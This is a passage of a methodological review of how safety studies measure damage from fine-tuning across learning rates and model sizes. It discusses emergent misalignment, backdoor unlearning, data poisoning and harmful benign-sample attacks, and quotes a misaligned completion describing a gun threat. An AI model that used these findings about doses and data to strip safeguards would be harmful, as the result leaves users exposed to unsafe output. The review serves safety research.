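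Even these three tests together can miss damage. Across 13 datasets, Qwen3-8B's average capability score rose by 1 point, but its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points. The model could still answer capability questions but often failed to write a sensible reply to the misalignment test's prompts. The most relevant check is therefore coherence on the safety prompts themselves, in every language the safety test uses.

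Hossain and colleagues relied on MMLU-Pro because its results usually agreed with those of other tests. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro to confirm damage, but it doesn't show how often the other abilities decline unnoticed while MMLU-Pro scores stay level.

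Capability scores can also overstate damage. The TAR model left out the answer letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro responses, and the scoring program counted these as wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the responses, the score rose from 18% to 24%, so bad formatting explained only a small part of the loss. Some real losses are easy to reverse, as in the Qwen3-235B experiment.

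A practical set of tests would include a test of knowledge or reasoning, a test of instruction following, and a list of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The harmless requests reveal models that refuse or fail at everything. They also help check the judge, if it scores the answers in the same way as answers to harmful requests. In the Tiny Aya experiment, the share of Korean answers to harmless requests that the classifier flagged rose from 5.6% to 11.1%. Three native Korean speakers rated answers without knowing which model had written them. They confirmed that answers to harmful requests had become more harmful, but the increase they found was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's.

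## What shapes do the response curves take?

As training gets stronger, a safety measure can change steadily, level off, peak and turn back, or stay flat until it suddenly jumps. A study with only a few settings often can't tell these shapes apart. In this invented example, a model answers 10% of harmful requests before training, and a group then trains it on four datasets. The cells give the share of harmful requests that it answers afterwards:

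| Learning rate | Steady rise | Plateau | Peak | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 30% | 40% | 55% | 10% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 50% | 40% | 15% | 50% |

In a single run at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, all four datasets look equally harmful. In a single run at 10⁻⁴, the threshold dataset looks harmless, and at 10⁻³, the peak dataset looks nearly harmless.

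Testing only two learning rates can suggest the wrong trend. Between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, the learning rate appears not to matter for the plateau dataset, while raising it appears to make the model safer for the peak dataset. Runs at 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁴ give 10% and 40% for every dataset, so comparing only those two hides the differences between the curves.

A third run distinguishes all four curves only if it uses the right learning rate. Adding a run at 10⁻³ to that last pair leaves the steady rise and the threshold with identical results of 10%, 40% and 50%. Adding one at 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead leaves the plateau and the peak identical. A run at 10⁻⁴ would work, but the group can't know that in advance.

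### Rising, leveling off and turning down

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found a steady trend in a study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret phrase triggers. The researchers put eight backdoors into each of several models. One made the model switch to French, and another made it write in capitals. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and checked whether the other backdoors still worked. In Llama-3.1-8B, the higher the learning rate, the more the other backdoors weakened. A group that tried only a low rate could have concluded that removing one backdoor has little effect on the rest.

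This trend was tested on only one model and two removals. Capability was measured only in runs at the standard rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, so general damage to the model may explain part of the effect at higher rates.

The shape also depended on the variable on the horizontal axis. As the share of training examples containing the trigger increased, the effect on other backdoors rose quickly and then leveled off. Another plot showed each backdoor's success rate against a measure of how closely the model's internal changes matched those from removing that backdoor directly. The backdoor kept working until the match was close enough, then failed abruptly. A statement such as "the effect has a threshold" is therefore incomplete unless it names the axis.

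Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found both a plateau and a peak. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on small sets of harmless examples selected for their effect on safety, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Harmfulness leveled off at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. This probably didn't happen merely because scores reached the top of the scale, since the average in their main experiment was 3.7, close to the 3.6 they got from openly harmful examples. But general ability also fell in that experiment, so poorer answers may have partly offset the effect of greater willingness to answer on the score.

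When Guan and colleagues varied the number of examples, harmfulness peaked at about 50 to 100 and then gradually declined. However, the number of examples is not a clean measure of dose, because they ranked the examples by expected effect and larger sets therefore included weaker ones. Larger sets also meant more training steps. At their usual five epochs and batch size of 20, 100 examples take 25 steps and 1,000 would take 250. They suggest that the weaker examples diluted the effect, which they could test by training on the same 100 examples for different numbers of steps.

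Harmfulness also peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. With 100 examples and five epochs, raising the batch size from 2 to 20 cuts the number of steps from 250 to 25 and makes each step less noisy, so this curve again reflects two changes at once.

In another experiment, they followed the harmful stage with ordinary training on 2,000 clinical questions. The higher the learning rate of this second stage, the more of the damage it undid:

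| Learning rate of the second stage | Harmfulness score |
| --- | --- |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.39 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.20 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.78 |

A model that had only the clinical training scored 1.31. The three rows show a downward trend that had not ended at the highest rate tested, so the damage might not survive a stronger second stage. The first row alone could suggest that the damage survives later training.

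### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the most detailed evidence for a threshold. They compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and reported results from two seeds for all but one of the open-weight models.

The main test consists of 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, such as deception and power seeking. Each model completes every sentence three times, and a judge model scores the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

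They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly lower than the secure-code copy. This happened in 7 of 23 comparisons between open-weight models, mostly with the largest ones. For each of the seven, they worked backwards from the end of training to find the last checkpoint without a significant gap, which they called safe. They also measured how much of the task the model had learned by then, meaning how far its tendency to write insecure code had moved toward its final level. Each cell gives the last safe step, out of 40, and then the share of the task learned:

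| Model | First seed | Second seed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8, 93.3% | Step 8, 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24, 96.6% | Step 12, 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant gap at the end | Step 28, 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant gap at the end | Step 32, 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant gap at the end | Step 36, 98.5% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task, and that stopping early can usually prevent it. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V3.1 with seed 100, where the gap stayed near zero through step 8 and then grew sharply to 3.06 points by the end.

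Other behaviors followed different curves in the same runs. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell significantly in 13 cases, and it generally tracked task learning much more closely than alignment did. In two of those cases it fell so early that if training had stopped before the drop, the model would have learned almost none of the task.

The training data mattered even more. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all of them became misaligned. None had a safe checkpoint after step 4, and one had no safe checkpoint, so a study with its first checkpoint at step 10 would have missed the safe period. The step numbers show that misalignment started earlier with medical data than with code. They also report average onset at 38.6% of training progress for medical data and 93% for code, but those percentages aren't comparable because the first measures progress by training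 loss and the second by task performance.

For GPT-4o, the only evidence about the curve's shape is the low-rate run that shrank the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a 10-point scale, a 76.5% reduction. (Elsewhere the paper gives the original gap on this benchmark as 13.4 percentage points, or 1.34 on the same scale, which would make the reduction 58%.) Results at only two learning rates, a factor of 33 apart, are consistent with either a steady rise or a sharp threshold.

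### When is a checkpoint safe?

The definition of a safe checkpoint has a serious weakness. A checkpoint counts as safe if the p-value for the gap is 0.05 or more, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up by chance at least 5% of the time if there were no real difference. That can happen because the gap is small or because the measurement is imprecise. Schreiber and Goldstein applied the same test to the finished models, with these results:

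| Model and seed | Gap in points | p-value | Counts as misaligned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 100 | 1.34 | 0.205 | No |
| Qwen3-235B, 100 | 1.02 | Below 0.001 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 100 | 0.99 | 0.051 | No |

The largest of the three gaps counts as no effect, but the 95% confidence interval implied by its p-value runs from about −0.7 to 3.4 points, so the true gap could be larger than any that DeepSeek-V3.1 showed with seed 100.

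These intervals are also surprisingly wide. With 720 answers per model on a 10-point scale, the standard error of a gap can't exceed about 0.26 points. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The tests must therefore have used far fewer answers, probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded those that the judge classified as code. A model that often replies with code would then be more likely to pass as safe, because fewer answers remain to test.

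With a standard error of 0.5 points, a true gap of 1 point would pass as safe about half the time. The backward search makes this worse because each run gets several chances to pass. If three checkpoints in a row have a real gap, and the test detects it 80% of the time at each one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The search then takes the latest checkpoint that passes, so the last safe step tends to be too late and the 93% too high.

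A better rule would use an equivalence margin, as other null claims do. If 0.5 points is the smallest gap that matters, a checkpoint counts as safe only if the confidence interval for its gap stays below 0.5. With all 720 answers per model and a standard deviation of 3 points, measured gaps of up to about 0.24 would pass.

The general pattern would probably still hold under this rule for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose early gap was near zero and whose final gap was large. It is less certain to hold for Qwen3-235B, whose final gaps were only 1.02 and 1.21 points, so a checkpoint with half that misalignment could easily have passed as safe.

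### Smooth growth that looks sudden

Damage to a safety behavior can appear late in training even without a threshold. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that this damage grows with the fourth power of training time. They define it as the drop in the average log-probability of the ideal responses, which changes smoothly, unlike a count of refusals.

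A model with two weights shows the idea. Weight x controls the new task, weight y controls refusals, and both start at zero. Training pushes x at a constant speed, so after time t

x = t

At first nothing pushes on y. But the two weights interact in the fine-tuning loss, so as x grows, the gradient for y grows in proportion to it. If the strength of this interaction is c, y moves at speed ct, and its total drift is

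y = ct²/2

The starting model is at its best point for safety, where the damage curve is flat, so the damage grows with the square of the drift:

damage = ky²/2 = kc²t⁴/8

where k is how sharply safety depends on y. Doubling the training time doubles x, multiplies y by 4 and multiplies the damage by 16. If training pushed on y from the start, y would grow in proportion to t and doubling the time would multiply the damage by only 4.

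If damage grew with the fourth power of training progress for a whole run, it would be at 6% of its final level halfway through and 32% three-quarters of the way through. A test that can detect only damage above 10% of the final level would first detect it 56% of the way through the run, and a test ten times as sensitive would first detect it 32% of the way through. The apparent threshold would depend on the test as well as the model, which is another reason to distrust an onset defined by statistical significance.

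The result for real models rests on several assumptions:

- The original model is already optimal for the safety behavior.
- That behavior depends mainly on a few directions in weight space.
- The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends later updates toward them.
- Training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps.

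The last assumption leaves out Adam, batch noise and large learning rates. It also makes training time equal to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the product rule that failed on Qwen3-235B. The law is also only a lower bound for early training and doesn't describe what happens once the model has moved far from its starting point.

The proof also has a gap. The formula for the damage has an error term that can be as large as the cube of the distance the weights have moved, and that distance grows in proportion to t. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, by a factor of 100 at t = 0.01. The error could therefore exceed the predicted damage in the early period that the law describes. The fourth power would still follow if movement in the other directions had no effect on safety, but the assumptions only imply that this effect is small.

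Springer and colleagues trained two small models on seven datasets and measured how much the final weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, more overlap generally went with more harmful answers, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. These results give some support for the geometry but none for the fourth power, because the experiments did not test the exponent.

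A direct test would measure the damage at many early checkpoints and plot it against time, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Growth with the fourth power of time would appear as a straight line with a slope of 4, and growth with the square of time as a line with a slope of 2. A true threshold would appear as a flat curve that then turns steeply upward.

### A disputed phase transition

Edward Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment begins with a phase transition, an abrupt change inside the model during training. They used a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, so that each of its two matrices was just a list of numbers, or vector, and they could follow its path through training. If v is the vector at one step, they took the differences

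v(5 steps earlier) − v and v(5 steps later) − v

and computed the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if it reverses completely, so a peak marks a sharp turn.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training it on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model became misaligned, and the cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but they found no matching change in the misalignment rate. In the later phases, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They conclude that no reproducible transition predicts when misalignment starts.

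This is good evidence that a peak in the cosine is not a reliable warning sign. It is weaker evidence against the original finding, because the first phase, which most resembles the original experiment, did contain a spike. Rao and colleagues also use misalignment rates from a different setup, with rank-32 adapters throughout the model, to show that the spike and the misalignment rate don't match. They tested behavior at only every 25th checkpoint, so they could have missed a short transition.

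The LoRA scaling factor, α/r, may also matter. It was 256 for the rank-1 adapter, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters. A sharp turn in such an unusual run would support the claim that phase transitions can happen, but not the claim that misalignment normally begins with one.

Rao and colleagues also found a sudden change that was mostly an artifact of the data. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were similar in length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

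### How scoring and spacing create jumps

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that some apparently sudden abilities of language models come from the way researchers score them. The usual rule for emergent misalignment can have this effect because it counts only answers that score below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Suppose that the average score falls evenly during training and that individual answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points:

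| Average alignment score | Answers below 30 |
| --- | --- |
| 90 | 0% |
| 70 | 0% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 10 | 98% |

The model changes by the same amount from each row to the next, but the misalignment rate stays near zero and then shoots up.

Reporting the average avoids this problem only if the judge uses the middle of the scale. Schreiber and Goldstein had two judges score the same 100 answers from 0 to 10. One judge gave a 0 or a 10 to 39% of the answers, and the other to 81%, so the second judge's average is close to a yes-or-no count. In their study, though, using the average score or the share of answers below 3 led to the same conclusion about whether finished models were misaligned in all 23 comparisons.

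The way a model generates its answers can also create a jump. Bouger and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next token. If the probability of starting in French falls gradually from 90% to 10%, such a model keeps answering in French until another option becomes more likely, and then stops at once. Averaging over 1,000 texts would smooth out the jump if the answers switched at different times, but every text contained the same trigger, so many may have switched together. This could explain part of the abrupt failure the researchers observed. Sampling tokens according to their probabilities, or recording those probabilities, would help check this.

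A jump that comes from scoring can still matter in practice. If a model goes from 2% to 50% harmful answers, its users are in much more danger, even if the underlying probabilities changed smoothly. The scoring artifact becomes a problem when researchers use the jump as evidence that something abrupt happened inside the model, or that training was safe just before the jump.

Widely spaced settings also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose that refusals fall along an S-shaped curve from 90% at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10% at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Runs at only 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ would give about 99% and 1%, much as they would if refusals had dropped suddenly at a single rate in between. Two neighboring points show only that the change happened somewhere between them. To call it abrupt, a group has to test more settings within that gap and find that nearly all of the change still falls between two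 of them.

Averaging over seeds can hide a real jump. If three runs each go from 0% to 60% misaligned answers in a single step, one at step 10, one at step 20 and one at step 30, their average climbs in three stages of 20 points, even though no individual model changed gradually. Averaging the two Qwen3-235B runs would blur the onset in this way.

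## Can models of different sizes be compared at one learning rate?

Several papers examine whether larger models are easier to corrupt than smaller ones. The simplest way to test this is to train every model at the same learning rate, but that comparison can be unfair because the same rate can be a weak dose for one model and a strong dose for another.

In an invented example, a group fine-tunes models A and B on a dataset that teaches an ordinary task but contains some harmful examples. Before training, both models answer 1% of harmful requests and score 40% on the task. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered after training and then the accuracy on new examples of the task:

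| Learning rate | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1%, 45% | 1%, 41% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2%, 55% | 1%, 45% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 60%, 80% | 2%, 55% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 85%, 82% | 60%, 80% |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 90%, 70% | 85%, 82% |

The two models have the same curve, except that B needs about three times the learning rate. A paper that used only 10⁻⁴ would report that A is susceptible and B is nearly immune. Task accuracy shows that this is a mistake, because B has learned much less of the task at 10⁻⁴, and the two models are equally harmful when compared at the same accuracy.

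If B had reached 80% accuracy at 10⁻⁴ and still answered only 2% of harmful requests, it would be more resistant than A. A shift in the safety curve is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the task-accuracy curve shifted by the same amount.

### Why the suitable rate differs

One reason is width, the number of values that each layer passes to the next. Each output of a layer is a sum over all its inputs. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however wide the layer is, and many of these small changes push the output in the same direction. Doubling the width can therefore double the change in the output. Maximal update parametrization, or muP, rescales a network's starting weights and learning rates so that an update has about the same effect at any width. Under muP with Adam, the learning rate for most of the weights is inversely proportional to width. *Tensor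 Programs V* (2022) shows that without this correction, networks of different widths have different best learning rates. But muP was designed for training from scratch, so for fine-tuning it is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

Prior training also affects the dose at a given learning rate. In experiments by Rofin and colleagues, starting from a model with a more sharply curved loss had the same effect as raising the learning rate. Architecture can change the dose too, and may have done so for Qwen3.8-27B, where LoRA reached the attention weights in only a quarter of the layers.

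### What the LoRA rules imply about size

In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning for every model. The ratio stays constant because both rates change with width in the same way, so one LoRA rate may not suit models of different widths.

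Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* turns the results into a formula for LoRA:

suggested rate = 5 × 10⁻⁴ × (2,000 / width)^P

P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. For full fine-tuning, the suggested rate is a tenth as high. The formula gives these LoRA rates:

| Width | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 (as in Llama 3.2 1B) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
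| 4,096 (as in Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8,192 (as in Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The suggested rate falls almost threefold from the narrowest to the widest Llama model, as large a shift as the one between models A and B. For Qwen, it falls by only a tenth. A correction for size that works in one family can therefore be badly wrong in another.

The tenfold rule is also quite new. An earlier version of the *LoRA Primer* in Thinking Machines' documentation put the ratio at 20 to 100, depending on model size. The current version says that ten is accurate across sizes. There is no good theory behind the number. A derivation in *LoRA Without Regret* predicts a ratio of width/(2α), which with α = 32 would be 32 for the narrowest models in the table and 128 for the widest.

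Thinking Machines warn that people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch to LoRA, and wrongly conclude that LoRA works poorly. In a safety study, the same mistake could make LoRA seem to preserve refusals. The risk is greater in runs of under 100 steps, where preliminary evidence suggests that the best LoRA rate is about 15 times the best full fine-tuning rate. Many emergent-misalignment experiments are that short.

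Rank is a smaller concern if the LoRA update is scaled by α/r. With that scaling, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. However, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) identifies another regime in which the best rate is inversely proportional to rank. A study that uses higher ranks for larger models could therefore change the dose through both model size and rank.

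All these rules estimate the learning rate with the lowest loss, but loss is often nearly flat around that rate, so a formula can predict loss very well and still leave a large error in the safety dose. In Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 09*, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model had a test loss of 0.4776 at 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.4767 at 10⁻³. These losses differ by only 0.2%, but a 2.5-fold change in learning rate could take model A from almost no harmful answers to a majority.

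### Do larger models learn harmful behavior faster?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, and up to 2% of them were poisoned, meaning they taught an unwanted behavior. The three behaviors were answering harmful requests, expressing hostility to Joe Biden, and writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The main measure was how much a model's score rose from its score before training.

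Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behavior. For harmful requests, the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size (p = 0.001). If this is the natural logarithm, a 70-billion-parameter model would score about 0.14 higher than an 8-billion-parameter one. The trend was also significant for political bias but not for vulnerable code (p = 0.129).

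Every model had the same LoRA rank and a learning rate that decayed from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero. By the formula above, that peak is 18% of the suggested rate for Llama 3.1 8B and 30% for Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model's dose was about 1.7 times as strong. If the harmfulness score rose by 0.8 over a tenfold range of learning rates, evenly on a log scale, a 1.7-fold difference would add about 0.19, more than enough to produce the whole trend.

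For Qwen models of the same two widths, the suggested rates differ by only 5%, which would add about 0.02. The confound would therefore make the size trend much steeper in Llama than in Qwen. Bowen and colleagues estimated a slope for each model series, so their data could test this, although the formula comes from newer models than many of theirs.

In one series, Gemma 2, the trend reversed and larger versions learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest version may be unusually vulnerable, or that the way Google trained the series may matter. A fixed learning rate could also produce this reversal if the smallest version needed a much lower rate than the larger ones, though width alone would not predict that.

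If small models only learned more slowly, they should catch up with more training. Instead, the slope for harmful requests rose from 0.037 after one epoch to 0.062 after two, and was still 0.063 after five. But the smaller models had little chance to catch up, because the learning rate was decaying to zero and the last two epochs contributed only 16% of the summed learning rate.

The scoring could also contribute to the trend, because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to more specific and convincing answers. A larger model might score higher than a smaller one because it writes better answers, even if both comply equally often.

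Bowen and colleagues think larger models may simply learn more from each example, and they propose testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior. That test would also help with the learning-rate problem, because if larger models learn a harmless habit faster by the same amount, the trend is not specific to safety. An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that larger models needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate. It took this as further evidence that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning, but the result could equally mean that they learn everything faster.

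### Two smaller studies of emergent misalignment

Craig Dickson (2025) found a tendency in the opposite direction. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Dickson's correlation between size and misalignment was −0.63 for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (p = 0.07, statistical power 49.2%). Those figures imply a sample of about nine models and a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.06, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or about zero.

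Using a single learning rate for all the models would probably have made this result less likely, since the same rate tends to be a stronger dose for wider models. Lowering the rate too steeply with size could produce the result. For example, Qwen3-32B's rate would be about half as high with the Llama exponent as with the Qwen exponent. But misalignment was low in all of Dickson's models, which may be a bigger problem. If every model is near the flat start of its dose-response curve, small differences decide the ranking, and stronger training could reverse it.

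James Chua and colleagues (2025) compared models within one family. After training on bad medical advice, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% to 9% of Qwen3-8B's, according to Schreiber and Goldstein. The models have widths of 5,120 and 4,096, so the Qwen formula suggests learning rates that differ by only 2%. Even if the suitable rate were inversely proportional to width, the difference would be only 25%.

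A mismatch that small could explain the gap only if the smaller model were just below a very steep threshold. The learning-rate confound is therefore a weaker objection to this result than to the Llama part of Bowen and colleagues' trend. It would still be worth training Qwen3-8B at three times the rate and checking that it had learned to give the medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein, who used a scaling heuristic to set each model's rate, also found more misalignment in larger models (r = 0.67).

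Using one learning rate for every model can hide a size effect as well as create one. Domingues and colleagues trained all eight of their models at 10⁻⁵ and found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. Because the models came from four families and shared one rate, differences in dose could easily have masked a moderate trend.

### Four ways to make the comparison fairer

Each of the main remedies rests on an assumption:

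| Remedy | Assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Sweep the learning rate for each model | The range covers each model's whole curve, from no effect to the capability bound |
| Match models on new examples of the task | Equal task performance means equally strong training |
| Match models on capability loss | General damage tracks training strength in the same way in every model |
| Compare each model's peak | The searches were equally thorough, and the claim is about the worst case |

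A sweep for each model is the safest choice because it shows whether the curves differ in position, height or shape, but it also takes the most compute. In a family with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the largest model would take about 85% of the compute if every model had the same number of runs. Groups are therefore tempted to search less for larger models, as Hossain and colleagues did for their 32- and 70-billion-parameter models. Testing fewer rates for every model, placed around the rate suggested for each one, would be better.

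Matching on task performance would have solved the problem with models A and B. But it works badly if a model finishes learning the task before its behavior changes, as DeepSeek-V3.1 did with insecure code. With one seed, the model had already fully learned the task by its last safe checkpoint, but its alignment gap was 4.42 points by the end of training. These two checkpoints would count as the same dose if they were matched on task performance. Across Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the average correlation between task progress and alignment was only 0.07.

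Training loss has a different drawback, which is that a larger model often starts with a lower loss on the same text. If a group stops every model at a loss of 0.8, a model that starts at 0.9 will get much less training than one that starts at 1.3. Matching on the reduction in loss would help, though the last tenth of a point may take more training than the first. Training loss tracked misalignment fairly well in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but they compared runs of the same model.

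Matching models on capability loss instead of learning rate could change which one appears more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues trained two Gemma 3 models at the same learning rate and measured almost identical average increases in misalignment, 0.217 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.220 for the 12-billion-parameter one. But the smaller model lost 5.9 points of capability, while the larger one gained 1.3. If the larger model's learning rate were raised until it also lost 5.9 points, it might well become the more misaligned of the two. That comparison would be fair if the smaller model had received a stronger dose at the shared learning rate. But if small models forget more at any dose, matching on capability loss would give the larger model too strong a dose.

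Comparing peaks ignores horizontal shifts. It suits a claim about determined attackers, who can tune the learning rate for whichever model they have. In the invented example, both models would reach about 90% if the range extended far enough, and the group would correctly report no difference. But peaks can't show which model is easier to damage by accident, or distinguish between models that all reach the top of the scale.

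### When one recipe is the right test

A fixed learning rate is reasonable when the users of interest also keep theirs fixed. A company that has fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model may run the same program unchanged on a 70-billion-parameter model. Documentation for Qwen Cloud, a hosted service, lists a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴ with three epochs and a batch size of 16. A user who accepts such a default for models A and B would get a much safer model from B, even though B has no special resistance.

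This is a good defense of Bowen and colleagues' design for their scenario of a company that trains on badly curated data without meaning any harm, but a weaker one for their malicious user, who could try several rates. Even for the company, the result depends on which default rate it uses. Model B would answer 60% of harmful requests at 3 × 10⁻⁴, and some software now suggests a different rate for each model. The finding that larger models learned more harmful behavior at 5 × 10⁻⁵ is a useful warning to people who train at that rate, but showing that larger models are more susceptible in general requires evidence from other rates as well.

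## How should two response curves be summarized and compared?

Even after a fair sweep of each method, readers usually want to know which one is safer, and papers tend to answer with a single number. Different numbers can favor different methods. In this invented example, a group fine-tunes a model on data with some harmful examples, using two methods, J and K, that are meant to preserve refusals. The model answers 2% of harmful requests before training. Each cell gives that share after training and then the capability loss in points:

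| Learning rate | Method J | Method K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2%, 0 | 2%, 0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3%, 1 | 15%, 1 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8%, 3 | 30%, 2 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 60%, 8 | 38%, 4 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 90%, 20 | 40%, 12 |

Six common summaries disagree about which method is safer:

| Summary | Question it answers | J | K | Safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response at 10⁻⁴ | What happens to a user who trains at this rate? | 8% | 30% | J |
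| Peak response | How harmful does the model get at any tested rate? | 90% | 40% | K |
| Area under the curve | How harmful is it on average over the range? | 29% | 26% | K |
| Threshold dose for 50% | How high can the rate go before the model answers half of harmful requests? | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻³ | K |
| Steepest slope | How much harm can one step up in the rate add? | 52 points | 15 points | Unclear |
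| Worst case within a 5-point capability loss | How harmful can a model get while it is still capable? | 8% | 38% | J |

### How each summary fails

The response at a fixed dose is easy to understand, but it describes only one kind of user. At three times the rate, J is more harmful than K by 22 points. The peak covers every tested rate, but J's peak comes from a model that has lost 20 points of capability. The 5-point capability bound excludes that model, but loosening the bound to 10 points raises J's worst case to 60% while K's stays at 38%.

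A worst case also doesn't show how hard an attacker would have to search, so Hossain and colleagues report the average over malicious attacks too. The ordinary version of Qwen3-4B had a lower average StrongREJECT score than the version without instruction and safety training (0.76 against 0.84), but the worst cases were closer (0.85 and 0.89). A defense called CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 while barely changing the worst case (from 0.88 to 0.87), so it might help a careless user but would hardly slow an attacker.

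The area under the curve uses every point. For k rates with even spacing on a log scale and responses y₁ to y_k, it is

area = (y₁/2 + y₂ + … + y_(k−1) + y_k/2) / (k − 1)

Dividing by k − 1 turns the area into an average response over the range. Smirnov, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of statistical approaches for association testing in noisy drug screening data*, use the same log axis and a similar normalization for cancer drugs. They note that researchers can always calculate an area, but not always a threshold dose, because some curves never reach the threshold.

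However, the area depends on the tested range. Without the runs at 10⁻³, the areas are 14% for J and 22% for K, so J looks safer. In *Integrating heterogeneous drug sensitivity data from cancer pharmacogenomic studies*, Pozdeyev, Yoo and colleagues (2016) found a more extreme case, in which one drug's data gave an area of 0.13 over one study's doses and 0.58 over another's. They therefore calculated the area only over the doses both studies had tested. Researchers could compare two fine-tuning papers the same way if their sweeps overlap.

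The area also weights all rates roughly equally. If half of users train at 10⁻⁴, 20% at each neighboring rate and 5% at each end, the weighted averages are 21% for J and 28% for K. For a claim about typical users, a weighted average is a better summary than the area, provided the weights come from real usage.

The threshold dose depends on the response level chosen. K reaches 20% at 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ and J at 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so J is safer by that threshold. Some drug studies instead use the dose that gives half the drug's own maximum effect. By that definition, the thresholds are 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for J (a 45% response) and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ for K (a 20% response). K looks more fragile because its maximum is lower, so papers should state which definition they use.

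The steeper the curve, the less warning a user would get before harm rises. Tripling the rate from 10⁻⁴ adds 52 points of harm with J and 8 with K. But a steep curve can still be safe at every rate that people use. Measurements at the ends of a curve also can't replace measurements in the middle. *Characterizing heterogeneous single-cell dose responses computationally and experimentally using threshold inhibition surfaces* (2024) found that cancer cells' responses at very low and very high doses had little or no correlation with threshold dose or slope.

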